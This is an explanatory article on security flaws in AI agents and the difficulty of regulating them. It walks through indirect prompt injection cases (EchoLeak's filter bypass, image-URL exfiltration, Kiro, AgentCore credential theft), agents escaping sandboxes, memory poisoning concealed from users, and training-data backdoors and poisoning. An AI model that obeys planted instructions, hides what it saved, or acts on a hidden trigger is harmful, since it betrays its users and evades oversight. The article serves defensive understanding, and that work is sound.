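# Security vulnerabilities introduced by advanced AI systems and the difficulty of regulating them

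## How AI systems are built and what makes software vulnerable

A security vulnerability in an AI system is a weakness that lets somebody turn the system against the people who run it or rely on it. Some of these weaknesses are common to all software, and others come from the way language models work. Language models take in text from strangers, and developers now connect them to email, files, payment services and command lines, so a model that goes wrong can take actions as well as produce text. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", reports that by mid-2023 tens of thousands of open-source projects had built in language models, many without basic protections. Governments want binding security rules for such systems, but these are hard to write, partly because the systems change within months and partly because the maker, the user and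 the victim often live under different laws.

### Models, weights and context

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. Its output depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers. The developer sets these during training by repeatedly adjusting them, first to predict real text better and later to give useful answers. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, even while people chat with the model. The weights are stored as files, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers publish theirs, and a model whose weights anyone can download and run is called an open-weight model.

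Training sets an AI model's weights; nobody writes them by hand. A programmer who finds a mistake in ordinary software can usually correct a line of code, but there is no such line to correct in a model that is too easily fooled. Its developer can train it further or put other software around it, and then test whether that helped.

The only information available to a model at a given moment is in its weights and its context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens supplied when the model generates text. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of tools, outside documents and the conversation so far. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can handle in one call.

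A developer's instruction to summarise an email and the email itself reach the model as a single stream of tokens. Developers label the parts and train models to give the labels weight. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that these measures impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The lack of a built-in distinction makes it possible for text to get a model to follow an attacker's instructions, which is called prompt injection.

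### One pass through the agent loop

An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in enough detail to follow one request through it.

Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, the folders the agent may write to, whether it may use the network, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages (the model's own earlier messages).

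The model can only produce text, so to open a file it writes a tool request, in this case to run the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the user's computer, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. With the README now in its context, the model produces another tool request, perhaps to edit the file. A single user request can take hundreds of calls to the model. The loop stops when the model returns a message for the user and no further tool request.

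The model proposes actions, and the harness carries them out with whatever access the user has given it. Because the harness is ordinary software, a programmer can write a firm check into it, such as refusing any command that deletes files. Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted author of code and having other software validate its output before anything runs. But these checks may not cover every tool. Codex has a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems, but Bolin notes that it applies only to the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

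The author of any README, web page, email or error message that a tool brings back has written part of the model's prompt. A planted sentence can remain available to the model after the original page has left the context window if it is copied into a summary or notes. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version when the window fills up, and Anthropic describes agents that write notes to a file and load them again later.

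### The vocabulary of a break-in

MOVEit Transfer is a product that organisations use to send and store files. It doesn't involve AI, so it is a convenient example for introducing the terms security specialists use. According to *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, a criminal gang called CL0P began breaking into MOVEit servers on 27 May 2023.

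The gang used a vulnerability in MOVEit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several definitions of the word, which roughly describe a weakness in a system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that someone may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the weakness. MOVEit's weakness was a type called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly written web page inserts whatever a visitor types, such as a name to search for, directly into a command. If the visitor types a name followed by a command of their own, the database may run both commands.

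Engineers made this kind of mistake long before the web. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces it to the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person could control the switch by whistling. AT&T fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. SQL injection has a similar fix, parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part of a command is only data. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, though MOVEit shows that rare flaws can still be expensive. Language models have no equivalent fix, and David C thinks they may never get one.

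Once inside, CL0P installed a small program that accepted commands over the web. The gang named it human2.aspx, after a genuine MOVEit file called human.aspx. The program could copy files out and create a new administrator account named "Health Check Service".

Privilege is what a person or program has permission to do, and the attackers started with none. *CVE-2023-34362*, the entry for this flaw in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an attacker gaining access to the product's database without logging in. The attackers could end up with an administrator's privileges, and CISA warned that victims who rebuilt the web server but kept the old database would also keep the gang's accounts. The standard way to limit such damage is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs.

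A confused deputy is a program that an outsider manipulates into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. MOVEit's web pages were authorized to query the database, and the attackers used them to run queries of their own. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to any tool they connect, and to consider what the attacker could do with it.

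A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can influence it or extract something from it. For MOVEit, this included every page the server exposed to the internet. An agent's attack surface is larger because it includes anything the agent reads. Dehghantanha sorts the entry points into eight groups: prompts and other content, the indexing of document collections, retrieval from those collections, tools, cloud services, memory, messages between agents, and the supply chain of components.

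A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The flaw in MOVEit was a zero-day on 27 May, so customers had no patch to install. MOVEit's maker, Progress Software, then announced the flaw and issued fixes, and on 2 June CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. From then on it was an n-day, a flaw with a public patch that some users have not yet installed.

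Some cases don't fit neatly into these two categories. In October 2026, researchers were preparing to disclose two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in the PHP programming language, which runs many of the world's websites. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the details leaked early. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. The flaws were probably no longer zero-days in the strict sense, since a planned disclosure normally means that the maintainers already know, but the risk to an administrator with an exposed server was much the same.

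### What a severity score can tell you

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates flaws from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or more counts as critical. PHP2Shell scored 9.2 and MOVEit's flaw scored 9.8. *CVE-2023-34362*, a record from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, gives the reasons for MOVEit's score. An attacker could easily exploit the flaw over the network without privileges or any action by a user, and the possible harm to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data was high in each case.

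These numbers describe how bad a flaw could be, not how likely anyone is to use it against a particular organisation. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Under the same guidance, if a supplier announces a flaw without giving details, the database's staff assume the worst and score it 10.0, so a 10.0 may reflect missing information rather than a flaw known to be severe.

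The difference between a flaw's severity and its risk matters more as the number of published flaws grows. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the company's threat researchers, gives monthly counts of 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, the researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers had exploited, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. Over 20,000 flaws were disclosed in July and August alone, so the known exploited flaws are well under 1% of the total. A security team that fixes flaws in order of severity score, starting from ten, will spend most of its time on flaws nobody is exploiting. Abdullahi advises also considering evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected machine is, and how much its loss would harm the business.

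The team also can't count on an official score for every flaw. The US database has had a backlog of unanalysed flaws since early 2024. NIST (2026), which runs the database, now chooses which flaws to analyse first and has moved the backlog from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities still get priority.

### Four problems under one name

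People say "AI security" when they mean any of four things:

- Attacks on an AI system. An outsider makes a working system misbehave, for instance by getting an agent to send out private files.
- Tampering with its parts. Somebody alters the training data, the weights or an add-on before the system uses it. Dehghantanha gives the example of a calculator plug-in that waits for certain prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges.
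- People using AI to attack others. The AI does what its user wants, and the victim may own no AI at all.
- Agents that breach systems nobody told them to breach. An agent with a legitimate task breaks into someone else's computer along the way.

A measure against one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, the Google researchers who counted exploited flaws think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack whoever has not installed it yet. Here people are using AI to attack others, so making every chatbot and agent immune to hijacking would not protect the owner of an unpatched file server from an attacker who runs their own model.

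These problems overlap. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) divide the field into the security of agents themselves and the use of agents in attack and defence, but note that an attacker can turn an agent into a means of attack. Tampering often has the same aim as a direct attack but can last longer. In Dehghantanha's classification, a malicious prompt typically persists for a session, while a compromised component can persist through the update channel. Restarting the agent may therefore clear the prompt, but it will not remove the component.

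Agents that breach systems on their own are the hardest case for security analysis, which normally begins by asking who the attacker is. Dehghantanha lists five kinds of attacker, none of which is the agent itself: an ordinary outsider, someone who controls content the agent reads, a saboteur in the supply chain, an insider, and a compromised outside service. Xu and colleagues come closer to covering this case with a category of threats that arise from flaws in the agent, such as poor decisions or goals that do not match its user's. The victim has still suffered a break-in, but there may be no person who intended it, and the question becomes what the developer or the operator should have done to contain the agent.

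### What an enforceable rule needs

A regulator can enforce a security rule only if four conditions hold. The rule must define what it covers, so that a company can tell whether it applies. It must impose a duty that an inspector can check, such as "install critical patches within two weeks" rather than "be secure". The regulator must have a way to learn that someone has broken the rule, and it must have power over the violator, such as a fine it can collect or a market it can close to them. Even the patching rule has problems. Someone has to decide which flaws are critical, and NIST no longer undertakes to analyse them all promptly. A MOVEit customer could have followed the rule perfectly in May 2023 and still lost its files, because the break-ins began before there was a patch. Violations can also stay hidden. CISA says that after an earlier raid on another file-transfer product, CL0P,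 the group behind the MOVEit break-ins, spent several weeks going through the stolen data and sending ransom notes to executives. The rule would also constrain only the customers, because CL0P would not comply with any rule.

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to write binding rules for AI. It applies to providers (those who develop an AI system or model and supply it in the EU, wherever they are based) and deployers (those who use a system professionally). The Act adds safety and security duties for the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and national authorities enforce most of the rest.

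## Finding the ways an agent can be hijacked

Someone has to work out how an outsider could take over a given agent before anyone can write a sensible security rule for agents or comply with one. With ordinary software, this mostly means looking for mistakes in the code. With an agent, it also means tracing how strangers' text could reach the model and what the model could do after reading it. Much of this is inventory work that an administrator can do with a list of the agent's tools and permissions.

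### Four lists and the paths between them

The first step is to list what the agent reads, what secrets it can reach, what it can do, and where it can send data. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, recommends a similar exercise. As Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) summarises it, Clinton asks about untrusted content, actions, the "blast radius" (how far damage from a hijacked agent could spread) and whether anyone could observe what the agent is doing.

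Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads their email and can open company files. The lists might look like this:

| List | Obvious entries | Entries that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Emails, attachments, shared files | Calendar invitations, email footers, web pages behind links, its own saved notes |
| Secrets it can reach | Every file the employee may open, the whole mailbox | Password-reset emails, the credentials the assistant itself logs in with |
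| What it can do | Search, summarise, draft and send email | Change who can see a file, edit its own settings, write to its memory |
| Where it can send data | Outgoing email | Links it opens, images that load from outside servers, invitations to outsiders |

It helps to note beside each entry in the first row who can write to it. Anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in the inbox. Shared folders often contain documents from outside too, such as a supplier's proposal that a colleague saved last year. An agent that opens the proposal is reading the supplier's text, even though the file is on the company's own network. Forcepoint, a security company, also lists support tickets, chat messages and PDFs with hidden text as ways for an attacker to reach an agent.

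People tend to underestimate the last row. An agent with no permission to send anything may still be able to leak data. Adversa AI describes a demonstration in which a researcher got Claude's web app to leak details from its memory without running any code. The app could follow links, so the researcher gave it a set of links in alphabetical order, and Claude spelled out the stored details by opening them one letter at a time. In another demonstration, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, the leak happened in the Mac program that displayed the agent's output, where no control on the agent itself could have stopped it.

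The next step is to look for ways that text written by an outsider could make the assistant do something the company would regret. In the most obvious case, a stranger emails an employee, who then asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The stranger's message contains instructions to find a salary spreadsheet and send it to an outside address, and the assistant follows them. Removing the assistant's permission to send email does not necessarily prevent the leak, because the assistant could put the salaries into the web address of an image in its summary. The employee's browser would then send the salaries to the attacker's server when it requested the image.

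Some attack paths involve no secrets. If the assistant prepares payments, a fake invoice might get it to replace a supplier's account number with the attacker's. Other paths do no harm at first. For example, an email might get the assistant to save a false note that it relies on weeks later.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these abilities prevents data theft, but it would not necessarily stop the fake invoice. A company that checks only for the trifecta will therefore miss some attacks that could cost it money.

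Once the company has found a path, it has to decide where to block it. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing somebody's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the assistant could not open company files while a stranger's email was in its context. That would protect the salary spreadsheet, but it would also prevent the assistant from looking up a customer's order to answer a complaint, which may be why the company wanted the assistant. A reasonable compromise is for the harness to allow access only to that customer's orders.

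The usual alternative is to have the employee approve each action, but this is weaker protection. A Notebookcheck article on AI browsers warns readers not to rely on permission pop-ups, because researchers got past Claude's. It also quotes Stav Cohen of the security company Zenity, who advises assuming that the agent will be hijacked and taking away everything it does not need. Sometimes this leaves the agent with too little to be useful. David C thinks a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

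### Why planted instructions work

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. In the salary example, the attack would go as follows.

The employee asks for a summary. The harness fetches the new emails and adds them to the context, after the developer's instructions and the employee's request. One email contains a paragraph addressed to the assistant. The model predicts the next token from everything in the context, and it has learned in training that requests are usually followed by compliance. If the planted paragraph looks enough like a request it should answer, the most likely continuation is a tool request to search for the spreadsheet. The harness receives a correctly formed request from its own model and runs it with the employee's permissions. The spreadsheet enters the context, and the model's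 next tool request sends it out, without the attacker having guessed a password or run any program on the company's computers.

David C says that labelling outside text makes injection harder, and cites Microsoft's work on marking data. But the labels are only more tokens, and the model learned how to treat them from examples, so an attacker may find an unusual phrasing for which that training fails. Attackers can also imitate the labels. Adversa AI lists a July 2026 paper on "agent data injection", in which the planted text is disguised as trusted metadata. The paper demonstrates the technique against four products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

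Parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, are more dependable because they work for every possible input. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, a language model may do so, whereas a database would just store the line. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to assume that a complete fix exists. Some then try blocking known phrases, which fails because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

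Even perfect labels separating instructions from data would not fully protect an assistant, because people often want it to act on what it reads. If an employee says "do whatever Maria asks in her email", Maria's instructions are legitimate although they arrive as data, and the assistant has to judge how far her authority goes. It should probably book a meeting room for her but not send her the payroll. Labeling her email as data doesn't determine which of her requests to follow, so some of the protection has to come from limits on what the assistant can do for anyone.

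Willison named prompt injection in a September 2022 blog post, by analogy with SQL injection. The early examples mostly involved people typing into a chatbot or a similar program. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could inject prompts without communicating with the model, by putting text somewhere the model would later retrieve it. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems, and described how it could steal data, spread between users and survive between sessions.

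### EchoLeak and its successors

The most instructive early case in a widely used product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and company files, much like the assistant in the example above. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Microsoft had a filter for prompt injection, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as if for a human reader. Copilot then produced an answer containing an image address that included confidential data. The browser fetched the image automatically, through a Microsoft service that the page's security settings allowed. The employee did not have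 to click anything. An attacker could have reached whatever Copilot retrieved, including emails, stored files and Teams chats.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its account in June, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected. The fix closed this route of attack without giving Copilot a way to tell instructions from data.

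The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* covers several more demonstrations from that summer, by Zenity. In one, tiny white text in a Google document got ChatGPT to leak data through its connectors, which link it to other services. In another, a ticket in the project-tracking program Jira led the programming tool Cursor to run code and expose passwords stored on the developer's computer. Salesforce confirmed that on 11 July 2025 it fixed a flaw Zenity had found. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviewed a list of disclosures from August and observed that every attack started by exposing a model to untrusted content.

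### The four attacks of July 2026

A year later, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four pieces of research that came out within about ten days in July, on a browser extension, connectors that change after approval, a cheap backdoor in a downloadable model, and poisoned memory. Constantin argued that all four exposed the same flaw. They all involve people trusting an agent with access that somebody else can misuse, but their technical causes and fixes differ.

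Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude operate a user's browser. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers at Manifold Security found a way for another extension to control it. Claude for Chrome has nine preset tasks, which start when the user clicks a button on Claude's website. The extension did not check that a person had made the click, so any other extension that could run scripts on that website could fake it. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. By default, the user still had to approve the task. In the "Act without asking" mode, the task ran silently, and Manifold raised the flaw's severity score from 7.7 to 9.6.

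Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and then closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying weakness under an earlier one. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found the same code, and there was still no patch on 14 July. Anthropic had already made one real improvement in May, when it limited outside scripts to starting the nine tasks. Until then, they could give Claude any instructions.

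Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker supplies no text for the model to misread. The bug is a missing check in ordinary code and is present whichever Claude model the user picks. The researchers say one line of code would fix it. An administrator who assumes that every agent flaw comes from the model could easily overlook a mistake like this, so other programs that can control the agent belong on the map too.

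PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* surveys changes to connectors and does not describe an attack. The company tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 (37%) changed. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained the ability to create, edit or delete things, and in some cases to send email. By the end of June, 283 connectors were adding their own instructions to the model's context.

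PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming. Many were probably just useful new features. Still, an administrator who approved a read-only connector in May may have had a very different one by July. A map of an agent's weak points should be dated and redone whenever a tool changes.

ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear used ten malicious training examples to plant a backdoor in an open-weight model, for less than $100, and get it to run an attacker's code. In that case the hijacking happens during training, before the agent reads any email.

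Another flaw from July fits the classic pattern. Adversa AI describes how researchers at Intezer attacked Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, by hiding one-pixel-high text on a web page. When Kiro's agent read the page, it rewrote its own settings file, and Kiro then ran an attacker-controlled program with the developer's privileges. The flaw received the number CVE-2026-10591 on 22 July, and Amazon fixed it in version 0.11.130.

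The settings file made this attack possible. Adversa AI also lists a study of seven escapes from sandboxes in Cursor, Codex and two Google products. The agents usually escaped by writing files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran, rather than by breaking through it directly. Permission to write files, which looks harmless on a list, can amount to permission to run anything if another program acts on those files. The mapping exercise should therefore include the programs that read what the agent writes.

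### AgentCore and the reach of one hijacked agent

These attacks all start with a single agent, and the damage they do depends on what that agent can reach. The clearest example so far is AgentCorruption, a chain of weaknesses in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's cloud service for running business agents. Zenity Labs disclosed it in October 2026. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), one prompt injected into one publicly accessible agent was enough to compromise every other AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region.

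The researchers first got an agent to use its web tool on an internal address where programs running on a cloud machine collect temporary credentials. Outsiders cannot normally reach this address, but the agent could, and it gave the credentials to the attacker. The credentials worked outside the agent, so the attacker no longer needed to manipulate a model.

What an attacker could do depended on the agent's role, which is AWS's term for a set of permissions. The default role allowed an agent to read, change and delete all the other agents in the same account and region. An attacker could download their code, read their private conversations, steal stored credentials and alter their long-term memories. An attacker who hijacked a company's website chatbot could therefore compromise its payroll agent, even if the company had kept that agent away from the public.

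The excessive permissions were publicly known before October. In June, *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) showed that AgentCore's starter toolkit came with an overly permissive role and demonstrated how attackers could exploit it. Developers under time pressure tend to keep the defaults, so an overly permissive default can create the same vulnerability at many companies.

Prompt injection may have no complete fix, but conventional measures could have prevented most of the damage here. If the web tool had refused to visit internal addresses, the agent could not have collected the credentials. If each agent's role had covered only its own data, the credentials would have been much less useful to the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, makes the general point in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that choices about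 memory, tool permissions and delegation between agents can contain or amplify such weaknesses. A map of the secrets an agent can reach therefore has to include the secrets of every agent it can control.

### Poisoned memory

Most injected instructions have no effect after the session ends. But in an attack called memory poisoning, the attacker gets a false note saved in the agent's memory. The note comes back in later sessions without the original email, and it looks like something the agent learned from its user.

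Forcepoint lists what attackers would like an agent to remember, including a fake support contact, supplier or approval procedure, and a preference that weakens security. None of these looks like an attack in a file of notes, because a good assistant should record similar information, such as a new telephone number for the company's bank.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether one email could plant a false memory in assistants such as OpenClaw, which keeps its memory in text files. They assumed that the attacker could not see the victim's agent and had only one try. Earlier benchmarks often started with an already corrupted memory, which skips the hardest part of the attack. The researchers instead sent the attack emails through a real mail server, mixed in with harmless ones. An attack succeeded only if the agent saved the false memory,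 did not reveal this in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of it.

To write the emails, the researchers built their own copy of a typical agent and trained a language model against it. The model earned a high score when the copy saved the false memory and did not mention it to the user. The trained model then wrote one email for each of 56 new test cases. With GPT-5.4 running OpenClaw, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the agent checked the mail in the background, and in 75% when the user had asked it to. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these rates may not apply to current models. The attack also worked against agents and memory systems that the researchers had not used in training.

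Handwritten emails that asked the agent to save something and not mention it failed every time against both of these models. When a few obvious attacks on an agent fail, that is only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

The attack was harder to hide when the agent was talkative. With a model called MiniMax-M2.5 and a user present, the attack planted the false memory in 98.2% of cases but stayed hidden in only 21.4%, because the model tended to include its reasoning in its replies. Developers generally train agents to be more concise, which makes them more pleasant to use but gives users less chance to notice a false memory.

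eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026) describes ZombieAgent, a similar attack on ChatGPT that the security company Radware demonstrated in January. It used ChatGPT's connectors to steal data and could make the assistant spy persistently on the user's accounts.

Restarting a poisoned agent does not remove the false note from its memory. Someone has to find the note and delete it, which is much easier if the system records where each note came from. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* suggests that users occasionally check what is stored in their memory settings, but acknowledges that many never will. For a company, a better precaution is to prevent the agent from writing to memory while it is handling a stranger's text, or to hold such notes for a person to review, although the assistant will then learn less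 from the messages it receives.

### What people have planted so far

All the work described so far comes from researchers who were trying to find flaws before criminals did. Their demonstrations show which attacks are possible but provide little evidence of how often anyone attempts them.

Memory poisoning already has a commercial use. In February, Microsoft (2026) described links that open a user's AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt, including instructions to change its memory. Companies had put these links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, so that a reader who clicked for a summary also made the assistant favour the company in future. Press reports put the total at more than 50 prompts from 31 companies. This is closer to aggressive marketing than to theft, but a criminal could use the same kind of link to add a fake bank contact to the assistant's memory.

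Two groups have searched the open web for injections. In April 2026, Google published a study based on Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for common phrases from known injections, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage was a real attempt, and then checked the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most of the phrase matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

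Most of the real prompt injections Google found on websites were harmless or merely annoying. Some were pranks that changed the assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Many told AI agents to keep away, and one site lured them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, which it described as less sophisticated than the rest. Its example was a website author running an experiment. Other commands were meant to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought they were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

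The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or a great many. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint published its own examples from the web in the same week.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates, and about 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display.

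Over half of the injections, 8,894, were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, 3,096 to detect bots, and 1,521 to manipulate a reputation, for instance by demanding a positive review. Some counted in more than one category. Only 13 were meant to extract information, and nine of those targeted only the system's standing instructions. At the time of the crawl, the typical injection was therefore written by a website owner annoyed by AI scrapers.

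These injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which showed that the injection was in a comment or a hidden field.

Both studies probably undercount skilled attackers, because they searched for familiar phrases that a careful attacker would avoid. The EchoLeak researchers, for example, avoided them by wording their instructions as if for a human reader. The studies also covered only public pages, and a criminal who wants a particular company's files has little reason to put instructions on a website when an email would reach the company's agent directly. Google expects attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated, since agents can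 now do more for whoever controls them and attackers can automate their own work. The low counts are somewhat reassuring for an administrator whose agent only summarises public web pages, but they are of little use if the agent reads a mailbox, because web archives do not include private email.

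## Checking models, data and add-ons from others

The attacks in the previous section reach an agent through the text it reads. An attacker can also tamper with an agent's parts before anyone assembles them. Suppose the company with the email assistant decides to build its own. It downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on sample conversations from a contractor, connects it to the customer database with somebody else's tool, and joins the parts with free code libraries. The company can check some of these parts fairly well, but no available check can show that the training data or model weights are safe.

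### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting training data that changes how a model behaves. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built models that refused to help with fraud but complied when the user added "pls" to the question. Ordinary testing can miss such a backdoor because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never type it.

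Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison because they train on so much of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

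The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

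The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

One person could easily put 250 pages on the web. But producing gibberish is one of the simplest things a backdoor could do. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted at this early stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study therefore shows that size alone does not protect a model, but it does not show that anyone could take over a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages.

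A company that rents access to a finished model can't inspect the training data and can only ask how the developer filters it. A company that buys fine-tuning data can at least read it and try it out. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which both checks fail.

Researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German words. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users, and fine-tuned another copy on the mixture. This copy answered in German for 72.0% of everyday questions that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't. With another small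 model, Gemma-3-4b-it, adding the clean data raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%. Training Qwen3-8B for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using 20 times as many of them raised the rate to at most 4.0%.

The likely explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and an everyday question contains no number task to set it off. The clean lists contain the task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for the share of the hidden trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

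L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76. These results are close to the experimental ones, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence for the explanation. The formula also doesn't explain why a very large amount of poisoned data sometimes works by itself.

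The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tests, each with a special system prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%.

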